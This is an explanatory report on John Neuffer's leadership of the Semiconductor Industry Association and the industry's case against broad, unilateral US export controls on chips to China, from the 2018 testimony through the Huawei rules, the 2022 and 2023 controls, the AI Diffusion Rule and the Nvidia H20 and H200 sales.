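# John Neuffer and the chip industry's case on AI export controls

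## John Neuffer and the argument against broad export controls

John Neuffer is a former US trade official who led the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group that lobbies for American chip companies, from January 2015 until Michael Robbins succeeded him on 1 October 2026. The US government tightened its limits on chip sales to China several times in those years. SIA accepted that national security required some limits, but it opposed broad ones the United States imposed alone. It argued that such controls take away the revenue that pays for American research and don't stop China, which can buy from someone else.

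Neuffer lived in Japan for 11 years and spent nine years as a political analyst at the Mitsui Kaijyo Research Institute in Tokyo, where he was a leading commentator on Japanese politics, according to the speaker biography in the Milken Institute's *John Neuffer*. He then worked for over seven years at the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements, handling Japan for more than five years and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) for two. His last job before SIA was running global policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group.

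SIA says it represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. When SIA (2026) announced Neuffer's retirement that January, it credited him with federal subsidies for chip factories, public research money and several trade agreements, but did not mention any victory on export controls. SIA chose Robbins, then head of the trade association for makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, to replace him.

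### How export controls work

An export control forbids the sale of a product or technology abroad, or requires the seller to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. One of its main tools is the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that firms need a licence to supply with controlled US goods. The government started the list in 1997 to keep goods from makers of weapons of mass destruction, and later widened the grounds for listing to cover other threats to US security or foreign policy. In practice a listing comes close to a ban, because BIS starts from a presumption of refusal in most cases, according to *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024).

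The controls can reach beyond American companies because the foreign direct product rule lets BIS claim authority over goods that companies make abroad with US technology or equipment. But a unilateral control, which one country imposes alone, usually leaves some foreign rivals free to sell. A multilateral control, which the producing countries adopt together, closes that gap if all of them join and enforce it.

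The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says the chip controls aim to keep the American lead in advanced chips and the computing that depends on them, and to slow China's progress, including in defence and intelligence. SIA shared the first aim but disputed whether broad controls would serve it.

### The 2018 testimony

SIA set out its case in *Written Testimony from the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2018), which it submitted to a House subcommittee hearing on 26 September about competition with China. The testimony ends with Neuffer's biography but is in the association's name, so the words are not necessarily his.

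The argument against broad export controls is that they cut the sales that pay for American chip research. China bought about a third of the world's chips in 2017, and US firms made $66.4 billion of those sales, a little over half. They had no larger share in any other region. US chip firms spent 18.7% of their revenue on research, the second-highest rate of any American industry, and that research keeps their chips ahead of foreign ones. If the United States alone banned sales to China, Chinese customers would buy from suppliers in South Korea, Japan or Europe, or in time from Chinese ones, and those suppliers would have more money for their own research. The American lead would shrink, China would still get its chips, and the US armed forces would eventually depend on a weaker industry at home.

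SIA did not put a price on this in the testimony, but its figures are enough for a rough estimate. It gave research spending as nearly $36 billion a year, so:

- US industry revenue: $36 billion ÷ 0.187 ≈ $192 billion
- China's part of that revenue: $66.4 billion ÷ $192 billion ≈ 35%
- Research that Chinese sales paid for: $66.4 billion × 0.187 ≈ $12.4 billion a year

If US firms lost every Chinese sale, found no other buyers and kept spending the same share of revenue on research, they would cut research by about a third. Each of those conditions is open to doubt. A firm with high profit margins could maintain its research spending and pay its shareholders less. But a firm whose shareholders insisted on their usual return might cut research by a larger percentage than its revenue fell.

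The chain of reasoning also has a gap. Congressional Research Service analysts point out that sales to China before 2018 brought in revenue for US firms but also let China develop some competitive capabilities of its own. The effect of that trade on the US lead therefore depends on whether it did more to fund American research or to help China catch up.

SIA complained about this problem at length. It told the subcommittee that Chinese officials and state-linked companies pressed foreign suppliers to hand over technology as a condition of entering the market, that Chinese cybersecurity rules forced firms to disclose intellectual property or find local partners, and that some Chinese institutions stole it. It put government support for China's chip makers at $90–100 billion. It proposed joint pressure with allies, which had worked in 2004, when the United States, the European Commission and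 Japan got China to drop a plan for a compulsory Chinese standard in wireless equipment.

SIA wanted national security and foreign policy to be the only grounds for export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It also asked for regular reviews so that the rules kept up with the technology, and for controls that all the major chip-producing countries would adopt. It said that unilateral controls generally fail to restrict technology that others develop outside the United States, and that they put American firms at a disadvantage.

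Under multilateral controls, US firms would still lose the same Chinese customers and the $12.4 billion, so their research budgets would be no better off. But South Korean or European rivals would not collect that money, and China would have a harder time replacing the chips. The case for acting with allies is therefore about US firms' position relative to their rivals and about whether the controls work.

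China's own plans also complicate the industry's argument. SIA told Congress that Beijing wanted domestic firms to supply at least 70% of the Chinese market by 2025, up from under 20%. If China meant to replace American chips anyway, American firms would have lost some of the revenue even without controls, and only the rest of the loss can be attributed to the controls.

### Two models of the loss

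SIA commissioned Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, to estimate the cost in detail, and the study appeared in March 2020. BCG took sole responsibility for the conclusions, though SIA had a stake in them. In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan divided the 2018 chip market into 32 product lines and estimated how much of each one Chinese device makers bought. They put the total at $109 billion, or 23% of world demand, and estimated that US firms supplied $49 billion of it, which was 22% of those firms' revenue.

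This is much less than SIA's $66.4 billion for the year before. The main reason seems to be that Varas and Varadarajan left out chips that go to Chinese factories for foreign products such as Apple's iPhone. With their narrower count, the rough calculation above gives a research loss of about $9.2 billion instead of $12.4 billion.

They then asked, line by line, how easily a Chinese customer could switch. Where a non-US supplier already had at least 10% of the world market, they assumed customers would move 50–100% of their American purchases. Where the only alternatives were small suppliers that together held at least 10%, they assumed 30–40%. Where US firms held over 90% of the market, they assumed no switching unless a ban forced it. They estimated that established non-US suppliers existed for about 73% of what Chinese buyers needed.

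The first scenario kept the existing Entity List restrictions, chiefly those on the telecoms company Huawei. US firms would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16% of their revenue ($36 billion) over three to five years. Only about $8 billion of the lost revenue would come from customers on the list. More than half, $19 billion, would come from Chinese companies that could still buy from US firms but chose to diversify their suppliers in case they were listed next. Most of the rest would come from a feedback effect, in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse products and lost sales in other countries.

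In the second scenario, a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers, US firms lost 18 points of market share and 37% of revenue ($83 billion), and South Korea became the world leader within a few years. Research spending fell by at least 30%, and by as much as 60% if companies tried to maintain shareholder returns.

Varas and Varadarajan cited Lucent, Nortel and Motorola as a precedent. These North American firms led the market for telecoms equipment in 2000, but by 2005 their combined revenue had fallen by 45%. They still spent 12% of revenue on research, so their research spending fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion, and European and Chinese competitors overtook them. The example shows how spending a fixed share of revenue on research can hurt a company when revenue falls, although the dot-com crash started this decline, not an export control.

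The full-ban scenario depends heavily on the assumption that suppliers in Asia and Europe can still use American design tools and equipment and sell to China. If the United States blocks those suppliers too, US firms still lose their customers in China, but much less of that business goes to foreign rivals.

In November 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a newer model in *Decoupling Risks*. It starts from 2024, when US firms earned about $77 billion in China, and has four scenarios in which they lose 10%, 25%, 50% or all of that revenue. Losing all of it cuts research spending by about $14 billion a year. As in the worked example, ITIF multiplied lost revenue by the research share (17.7% in 2024). To estimate who would pick up the lost sales, ITIF took each country's share of each type of chip from a later report by BCG and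 SIA, removed the United States and scaled up the rest. South Korean firms gain the most, at $21 billion, and mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion. Like BCG, ITIF assumed that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign sellers.

The two models differ widely on the milder case, Entity List restrictions. ITIF estimates a first-year loss of about $8 billion, because it assumes US firms would lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue. Varas and Varadarajan estimated $36 billion, because they expected nervous customers to leave as well. The estimate therefore depends largely on how buyers who are not on the list behave, which ITIF's model leaves out.

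### What happened to the forecast

Varas and Varadarajan's forecast period ended in early 2025, and the US share of world chip sales did not fall to 40%. SIA's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) put the share at 47%, and it was 50.4% in 2024. Greg LaRocca, SIA's own director of market research, put the 2025 share at 53.4%, the highest since 1984, in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026).

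| | US share of world sales | US revenue | US research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline (Varas and Varadarajan) | 48% | $226 billion | $40 billion |
| Forecast, Entity List limits stay | 40% | $190 billion | $30–35 billion |
| Forecast, full ban | 30% | $143 billion | $16–28 billion |
| Actual 2024 (ITIF) | 50.4% | $318 billion | $56.2 billion |
| Actual 2025 (LaRocca) | 53.4% | $425 billion | $76.8 billion |

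The first column is the fairest test, because the dollar forecasts assume a market the size it was in 2018. The miss is large, since the gap between 40% and 53.4% is worth about $107 billion a year in the 2025 market. The first scenario assumed only that the restrictions would stay in place, but from October 2022 the United States added controls on AI chips (the advanced processors that train and run AI models) and on the machines that make advanced chips.

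The forecast did not account for the AI boom. World chip sales rose from $630.5 billion in 2024 to $795.6 billion in 2025, then reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to SIA data reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). SIA's 2025 factbook still included an industry forecast of $738.6 billion for all of 2026 (SIA, 2025).

Neuffer himself described the demand in fairly general terms. In SIA's February 2026 release, *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (SIA later revised the total upwards), he named AI first among several technologies, including 6G and autonomous driving, that would "continue to drive robust demand for chips". LaRocca went further six months later and called AI a defining driver. By his figures, chips account for more than half of all capital spending on AI data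 centres.

The controls may still have reduced US firms' sales. Measuring the loss would require knowing what those firms would have sold in the same boom without controls, which nobody can observe. US firms' Chinese revenue grew from $66.4 billion in 2017 to about $77 billion in 2024, but their total revenue grew faster, from about $192 billion to $318 billion, so China's share fell from around 35% to 24%. ITIF's projections imply that Chinese revenue grew by only about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2024. The definitions behind the 2017 and 2024 figures may differ, and China's drive to buy local chips would explain some of the fall in share in any case, but this is roughly what one would expect if US firms were missing out on Chinese growth.

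The boom may also have reduced what the controls cost chipmakers. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the big memory makers, had sold their entire 2026 output of the high-bandwidth memory that AI servers need, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that has sold out loses little when it has to turn away a Chinese buyer, because another customer is waiting, but it would lose more in a slump.

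The full ban never happened, so the forecast of a 37% loss was never tested. The United States restricted only certain products and buyers, and US firms still sold about $77 billion of chips in China in 2024. The assumption about foreign suppliers didn't hold for long either, since the Dutch government, under American pressure, eventually restricted what the equipment maker ASML could sell in China.

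### What studies of firms have found

Crosignani and colleagues, in a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at what happened to individual American suppliers. They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations on BIS's lists by hand, used supply-chain data to find the US firms that sold to them, and compared those firms with others of similar size in the same industry. The sample covers all industries, not just chips.

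When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by about 2.5% more than market movements accounted for. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all suppliers together $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks became less willing to lend to them. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries.

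They also stopped supplying Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on. A similar effect made up most of BCG's first scenario, although BCG had expected the Chinese customers to end the relationship. Meanwhile, the listed companies formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from third countries earned more. So there is decent evidence for one part of SIA's argument, that a unilateral control costs American firms money and shifts business to others. The $130 billion is a one-off fall in market value, not a yearly loss of sales.

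Much of the later shift in chips has been towards Chinese producers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection that domestic firms would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. It attributes the wider move to local chips to a combination of fear of new controls, pressure from the Chinese government and better Chinese products, but it's hard to say how much each contributed.

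The evidence that lost revenue leads to less research is weaker. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which they took as a sign that the firms' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked directly at research spending by the 30 companies in the main US index of chip shares. He used their statements to investors to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared both groups' spending in the two years before and after each round of controls. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups raised research spending by about 30%. After the 2022 controls, the affected companies raised theirs by 68% and the others by 27%. Schumacher concluded that there was no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

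Schumacher gives the AI boom as one likely explanation for the 68%. The 2022 rules covered the chips and tools that AI data centres need, so the companies they hit were, almost by definition, the ones that gained most from the boom. The 68% is therefore not evidence that the controls helped. His sample also leaves out any company that had dropped out of the index by September 2024. His figures show no fall in research spending of the kind that BCG forecast, at least for these firms, but they don't measure how much more the same firms would have spent if they had kept all their Chinese customers.

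## Huawei and the China chip controls, 2019 to 2023

The first big test of SIA's argument came in May 2019, when the Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment company and a major buyer of American chips. By October 2023 Washington had expanded its controls from one company to all of China. Neuffer signed most of SIA's statements about Huawei. Its public statements on the 2022 and 2023 controls were unsigned, so they give the association's position but not necessarily his words.

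### Huawei on the Entity List

On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them anything that fell under US export rules, even ordinary goods, as the law firm Covington explained in *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). BIS based the decision partly on a criminal indictment that accused Huawei of deceptive acts to evade US law.

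In *SIA Statement on Escalation of U.S.-China Trade and Technology Tensions* (2019), released the same day as the listing, Neuffer called network security critical and asked officials to listen to industry and avoid harming American competitiveness. He did not ask them to reverse the listing. BIS soon allowed some dealings under a temporary licence, but SIA pointed out in an unsigned *Statement on Scope of Temporary General License for Huawei* (2019) that the licence covered only parts for servicing existing networks and handsets.

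The listing also had a large gap. US rules generally did not cover goods made abroad if American content was no more than a quarter of their value, so companies could keep shipping some chips from foreign factories. In a June statement from the Semiconductor Industry Association, Neuffer said it was "now clear some items may be supplied to Huawei". In August he asked for faster licences, particularly for products that foreign competitors could easily replace (*SIA Statement Following Commerce's Announcement to Extend the Temporary General License*). When the first approvals came in November, he welcomed them in *SIA Statement on Licenses for Exports to Huawei* (2019).

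Instead of letting American firms compete for those sales, the government could stop the foreign ones too, and in 2020 it did.

### How the 2020 rules reached chips made abroad

BIS changed the foreign direct product rule on 15 May 2020. Foreign manufacturers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with certain items that Huawei had "produced or developed", according to EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei*. The main target was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, which relied on foreign factories to make its chips. A foreign company could still sell Huawei a standard chip that someone else had designed.

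On 17 August BIS removed the condition that the design had to be Huawei's. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), it set out a test that works roughly like this:

1. Does the chip come from American technology? It does if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if a factory makes it with major equipment that is itself such a product. BIS counted equipment used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing.
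2. Does the chip have a link to Huawei? It does if the seller knows that it will go into, or help to make or develop, any part or equipment that Huawei produces, buys or orders. It also does if Huawei takes part in the transaction as buyer, intermediary or end user.
3. If both answers are yes, the seller needs a licence. BIS would normally refuse one, but it would consider chips for equipment below the 5G level case by case.

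Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a camera chip, has it made in Taiwan on American machines and sells it to a module maker in Vietnam. If the company knows the module will go into a Huawei phone, it needs permission from the US government, even if the chip never enters the United States. One trade association asked BIS to exempt chip technology that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier, and BIS refused.

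Neuffer objected more strongly to the August rule than to the May rule. In May he said the rule might cause disruption but seemed "less damaging" than "the very broad approaches previously considered" (*SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes*, May 2020). In August he warned of "significant disruption" and said he was "surprised and concerned by the administration's sudden shift" away from a narrower approach (*SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes*, August 2020). He repeated that sales of non-sensitive products to China paid for American research.

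This position was awkward for SIA because the August rule made the restrictions on American and foreign sellers much more equal. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) announced that it would restrict foreign-made chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said Huawei had been working through third parties to get American technology.

The most likely explanation for Neuffer's change of tone is that the May rule left American firms a chance to gain. If Huawei could no longer have its own chips made, it would have to buy other companies' chips. One commenter urged BIS to let American firms supply them, but BIS kept its presumption of denial. Many US firms also have their chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, so the August rule blocked sales that had still been legal.

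The US share of world chip sales barely moved afterwards, though a stable total can hide heavy losses at firms that depended on Huawei.

### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration applied controls to China as a whole. The new rules covered:

- **AI chips and supercomputers.** Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their leading AI chips to China without a licence, as CSIS explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The foreign direct product rule extended this to chips made abroad.
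- **Chipmaking equipment.** Firms needed a licence to export specified machines, and also to send unlisted goods to Chinese factories that made advanced chips.
- **Support from US persons.** American citizens and companies needed a licence to help those factories, even if the goods involved were not American.

*A Seismic Shift*, a CSIS paper, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. Earlier policy had aimed to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, now wanted as large a lead as possible.

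SIA's public response was mild. Its unsigned *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) accepted the security goal and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with international partners. Jimmy Goodrich, then SIA's head of global policy, was more direct in November, saying the rules would make American companies less competitive unless allies adopted similar ones (Broadband Breakfast, 2022).

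In January 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) sent BIS a much harsher assessment. It wrote that unless allies soon adopted the same types of control, the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive". The foreign direct product rule works only while foreign companies use American technology, so it gives them a reason to remove that technology from their products. SIA expected them to replace some of it overnight and some only after many years. It also complained that the foreign direct product rule now had nine versions, and that foreign buyers who couldn't follow them would avoid American products even where no control applied. If allies did not join, SIA wanted BIS to license civilian sales wherever comparable foreign products were available.

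SIA did not measure how many buyers had left for this reason. In later comments to the Treasury, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) cited a BIS survey which found that export rules on satellites had encouraged foreign organisations to avoid American space products. The survey is evidence that export rules can drive buyers away, but it does not measure how large that effect is for chips.

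### The 2023 appeal and the case for tighter rules

In July 2023 the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia went to Washington to argue against further limits. They met Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, among others, according to The Business Standard's *Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*. Tech Wire Asia reported that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief executive, argued that if Intel lost 20% or 30% of its market, it would need to build fewer factories.

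SIA published its appeal on 17 July, again without a named author. *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) asked the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted industry and experts more widely on whether current and possible controls were narrow, clear, consistent and fully coordinated with allies.

Supporters of the controls wanted stricter limits on advanced chips. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called on the administration to adopt them, Leonard and King (2023) reported in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*. Supporters could point to Nvidia's response to the 2022 rule, which restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.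 Li (2022) noted in *U.S. chip export restrictions against China likely to backfire*, an article in a Chinese state magazine, that Nvidia was soon exporting to China again with a chip designed to comply. This chip, the A800, kept the processing performance of the restricted A100 but cut the speed of its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, another chip that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 limits.

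BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed, so it could now restrict a chip for its processing performance alone, and added a limit on performance density, or performance relative to chip area. This stops a company from evading the main limit by splitting one powerful processor into several smaller ones. BIS also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so they couldn't buy through foreign subsidiaries, and extended the controls to more equipment and countries. Officials said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that advanced AI could improve military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance.

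SIA's unsigned reply, *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023), was sharper than its reply a year earlier. It argued that overly broad unilateral controls could harm the American industry "without advancing national security as they encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) told BIS that Chinese equipment makers had won 47% of Chinese chip factories' machinery tenders in the first eight months of 2023. It also argued that controls on less advanced products would backfire by giving Chinese suppliers a bigger market and therefore a reason to invest.

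In 2022 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, turned out to be making 7-nanometre chips with tools meant for the older 14-nanometre generation. Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher, in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), took this as a reason not to ban older tools, since a ban would hurt American firms and might not slow Chinese ones much. A supporter of controls could answer that SMIC was able to make the chips because it still had the older tools.

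The redesigned chips are stronger evidence for the supporters, because American-designed products supplied the computing power and BIS could stop those sales by changing the limit. The tender figures are better evidence for SIA, but they don't isolate the effect of the controls because, by SIA's own account, the Chinese government had told companies to design out American and other Western chips.

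### Whether the allies levelled the field

SIA and many supporters of the controls agreed that allies had to join. *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called for Japan and the Netherlands to enact similar rules. The allies' delay gave foreign firms an opening. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer who saw many good points in the 2022 rule, told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the rule would help their business in China (WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*).

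The three governments reached a deal in principle in January 2023. Japan's equipment controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, roughly nine and eleven months after the American rules. In its comments on the October 2023 equipment rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) set five conditions for a level field. All participating countries should have:

1. the same list of controlled items;
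2. the same exceptions;
3. the same policy on granting licences;
4. the same controls on particular users and uses;
5. a rule that no country may license a sale that another has refused.

The allies had made substantial progress towards a shared list of controlled equipment, but they had no equivalent of the Entity List, and their controls on particular uses were much narrower. An American company needed a licence to sell or service any equipment at an advanced Chinese chip factory. Competitors from Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel could still supply and service machines that were not on their own countries' lists. SIA was therefore right that American companies still faced stricter rules than their foreign competitors, although the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all now controlled the most important machines.

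BIS filled part of the gap by extending US rules to certain foreign lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto chips). A machine with any American content now fell under those rules if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory. BIS exempted machines from countries that controlled the same item themselves, at that point only Japan, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The order of events also raises a problem for SIA's request that Washington wait for full coordination. Japan and the Netherlands imposed their controls after the United States had acted alone, and it isn't clear that they would have done so otherwise. Still, one case can't show that moving first usually works.

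### Chinese retaliation

In its July 2023 appeal, SIA also warned of "continued escalatory retaliation by China". That May, China's internet regulator had barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, the largest American memory maker. Micron told investors that about half of its sales to companies based in China were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its total revenue. Its revenue in the previous financial year was about $31 billion, so at least $3 billion in sales was at risk.

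In early July China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It added some kinds of graphite that December and antimony in 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after another round of American chip controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cut US economic output by $3.4 billion.

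These sums are small compared with the roughly $77 billion that US chip firms earned in China in 2024. But Micron bore its loss alone, and a shortage of a cheap metal can hold up much more valuable products. SIA was right that China would go further. It is less certain how much of this the chip controls caused. The regulator gave security reasons for the Micron decision, and China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to new American tariffs.

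### Limits on American investment

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict some American investments in Chinese chip, AI and quantum technology companies. Investors would have to report some deals, and the Treasury would prohibit others. SIA's first response, which was unsigned, asked for a level playing field and access to the Chinese market, much as it had on export controls.

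In its September 2023 comments, SIA accepted a narrow programme but objected that the plan covered areas with no matching export control, such as general chip design software and some chip packaging methods. It also said foreign money would replace American money, citing a German investor that planned to put $700 million into Chinese start-ups. Of the countries and blocs with significant chip industries that SIA reviewed, only South Korea and Taiwan had some power to restrict such investments.

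SIA became more critical once the Treasury proposed detailed rules. In August 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about their unilateral nature, and that major allies did not appear "anywhere close" to having similar programmes. The European Commission planned to monitor investments until late 2025 before assessing the risks. SIA also cited a fall of nearly 52% in American investment deals in China between 2022 and 2023, and a 92% rise in European investment there in 2022. These figures cover different years and predate the American limits, so they can't show that the limits drove business to Europe.

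The argument about research money is also weaker for investment limits. An export control takes away a sale, while an investment limit stops a company from spending money in China but lets it spend that money elsewhere. SIA answered that foreign investors would also win the customers, whose orders keep American factories busy. The Treasury went ahead without the allies, and its rules took effect on 2 January 2025.

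## AI chip exports: the Diffusion Rule, the H20 and the bills in Congress

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration issued its last big round of China controls. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, restricted more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, limited sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Six weeks later the administration proposed to require licences for AI chip sales to most of the world. SIA, which had mainly been defending its members' sales to China, was now also defending their sales to countries such as India and Poland.

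### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. It sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, where most buyers could get AI chips without applying for a licence. BIS chose countries that had measures against diversion (the resale of chips to forbidden buyers) and an AI industry that would support American interests.
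- Most other countries, where large buyers needed a licence and each country had a cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, where the existing restrictions stayed in place.

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them. Once a country reached the cap, BIS would normally refuse further licences.

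There were ways round the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million units a year (about 1,700 H100s) under an exception for smaller orders. Large cloud companies could apply for a trusted status that let them build data centres abroad. American companies with that status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. The rule also put controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced AI models.

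BIS wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, supported the rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower licence-free allowance in the middle group. As a large buyer of AI chips, it had its own interest in where they went. Supporters later gained more evidence of smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, cited investigations which found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally within three months after the controls were tightened.

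### SIA's objections to the rule

Neuffer responded on the day of the announcement. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he said he was "deeply disappointed" that the government was rushing out such a large change days before a presidential transition and "without any meaningful input from industry". He warned that the change could do lasting damage by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

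In April the Semiconductor Industry Association sent BIS detailed comments. Some of its objections were about fairness, because the rule gave India and Luxembourg the same cap and put NATO allies such as Poland and Czechia in the middle group. The association also argued that one large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance, so companies would have a reason to apply early, ask for more than they needed and shut out competitors.

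SIA also found a flaw in how the cap worked with another January rule, which presumed that most advanced logic chips were meant for data centres. Chips often cross several borders before they are finished. If a factory in one country sent silicon wafers to another for packaging, the wafers would count against the second country's cap even if the finished chips went elsewhere. The same chips could count again at later stages, so countries with big packaging industries could reach their caps without keeping any of the computing power.

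SIA also complained that the limits would soon be out of date, because the performance of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years. But the cap applied to total computing power, so a country buying chips that were four times as fast would get a quarter as many and have the same capability. The cap would become outdated only if ordinary commercial uses came to need much more computing power, which SIA thought was already happening.

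SIA's larger claim was that the caps would push foreign customers towards non-American suppliers, even less advanced ones. It pointed to the overseas expansion of Alibaba's cloud business and to a Huawei data centre in Egypt. Those examples show Chinese competition in cloud services, but they don't show that China could replace American chips on a large scale. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. Even if Huawei had exported every chip and each had matched an H100, they would have filled the caps of only about four countries. In the short run, then, middle-group customers who couldn't buy American chips would mostly have gone without. The risk to American firms was greater in the long run, because customers who expected shortages would have a reason to help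 build up another supplier.

BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Neuffer's side got the result it wanted, though foreign governments had also protested and the new administration had its own reasons to drop a Biden policy. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

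### Selling Nvidia chips to China

The Trump administration was less consistent about China. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the October 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the government told the company it now needed a licence to sell the chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. Its revenue still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion.

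In July the administration reversed course on H20 sales to China, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from them. That payment partly undercuts the argument that Chinese sales pay for American research, since 15% is almost as large as the share of revenue that US chip firms typically spend on research. But Nvidia's profit margins were high enough to cover both the payment and the research.

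That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200 in return for a 25% share of the sales, which the government later collected through a tariff. By BIS's measure, the H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20. The administration later approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). The US still banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

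Critics of these sales say that computing power is one of the main advantages the United States has over China in AI, and that selling chips gives it away. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. If that is right, each H200 sold relieves a shortage that Chinese developers could not fix by spending more.

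The industry replies that these developers will buy Chinese chips instead, which will fund the development of better ones. In its April 2025 comments, SIA asked that any AI chip policy avoid creating demand for foreign alternatives, and that BIS check whether comparable foreign products were available in sufficient quantity. But if Chinese firms cannot make enough comparable chips, supporters could cite the same test as a reason to keep the controls for now.

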